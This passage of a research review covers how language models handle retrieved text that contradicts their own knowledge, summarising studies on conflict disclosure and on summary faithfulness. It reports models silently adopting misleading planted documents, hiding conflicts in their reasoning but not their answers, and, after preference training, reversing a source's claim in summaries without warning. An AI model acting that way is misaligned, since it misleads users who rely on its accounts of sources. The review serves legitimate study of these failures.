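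Other methods have the same goal. *Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model to use retrieved text when it is reliable and its own memory when it is not. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small detector to estimate whether the text is relevant, whether it is factually consistent, and whether the model could answer without it, then gives the model those estimates along with the question. Compared with prompting, this lowered the rate at which misleading text overrode the model's knowledge by 29.3 points. All these methods need the model to have a good memory, and training with passages can weaken its recall.

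### Telling the reader about the conflict

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* that models be judged by whether they disclose a conflict between sources, as well as by which answer they give. A good response would flag the disputed claim, correct it where possible, separate what the document supports from what the model adds, and let the reader check the answer. If the model refuses the task, it should offer an alternative.

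The models tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The questions covered health, psychology and economics, and every model could answer each of them correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model wrote convincing documents supporting plausible wrong answers. The multiple-choice tests also included two older collections. In those tests, only about a third of the answers flagged the conflict.

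In most failures, the model followed the document without mentioning a problem (silent adoption). In flagged adoption, it mentioned the conflict but still followed the document. Gemini and the two open models often mentioned a conflict in their reasoning but not in the answer, where a user would be more likely to see it.

In more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which readers most need flagged. Claude tended to refuse risky tasks, while GPT-5.4 tended to do them and correct the claim. Luo and colleagues used no system prompt and did not ask the models to report conflicts, so a simple instruction might improve these results. They call for training models to disclose conflicts but don't test a method for it.

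Preference training can make a model more likely to change a source's claim without disclosing it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how models summarise 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in each pair differed only in whether the central claim agreed with models' beliefs. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer. In Tulu 3 70B, an open model, the gap in faithfulness between claims that agreed with those beliefs and claims that contradicted them was 4.2 points after supervised training and 31.2 after preference training. On safety-related documents, the share of summaries that reversed the source's claim without warning rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

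When the researchers rebuilt the preference pairs in their own training run so that the faithful summary was the preferred answer, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The training objective may therefore not be causing the gap.

A strict instruction can also stop a model from adding disclaimers. Zahraei and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to be faithful and not to add any knowledge, opinion or judgement. It made most of the fifteen models more faithful, but five became less faithful. Before the change, Gemma 3 12B had often reported a claim accurately and then added a separate warning. Under the new prompt, its faithfulness on socially sensitive documents fell by 26.3 points. A team that wants warnings therefore needs to allow them explicitly and keep its claim checker from marking them as unsupported additions.

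### Different uses need different behaviour

Zahraei and colleagues separate requests to report a source from requests for advice. A reasonable way to choose is to consider both this distinction and whether the model or the document is more reliable.

| Use | What the model should do when a snippet contradicts its memory |
|---|---|
| Answering from an organisation's own rules | Follow the snippet |
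| Summarising a document or recording a patient's reported symptoms | Report the source accurately and put any disagreement in a separate note |
| Advising on a drug dose or another risky action | Flag the conflict and not present the doubtful claim as advice |
| Answering general questions from the open web | Weigh the snippet against memory and disclose the conflict |

Paired documents and counterfactual training suit the first two uses. Knowledgeable-R1 suits the last, provided the model knows the subject well and the facts rarely change. For medical advice, even a model that resists most false text can be wrong too often to choose between sources without telling the user, so disclosing the conflict matters more than which source the model follows. CUB's trade-off between following relevant text and ignoring irrelevant text also applies here.

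The shop belongs in the first row. If last year's returns page gives 45 days, the model can't correct it from memory, because it remembers "30 days" and not the current 14-day policy. Both pages disagree with that memory, so a disagreement doesn't show which page is current. Training the model to rely on its memory would only bring back the original error. If the prompt contains both the old page and the current one, the assistant could also mention that they disagree.
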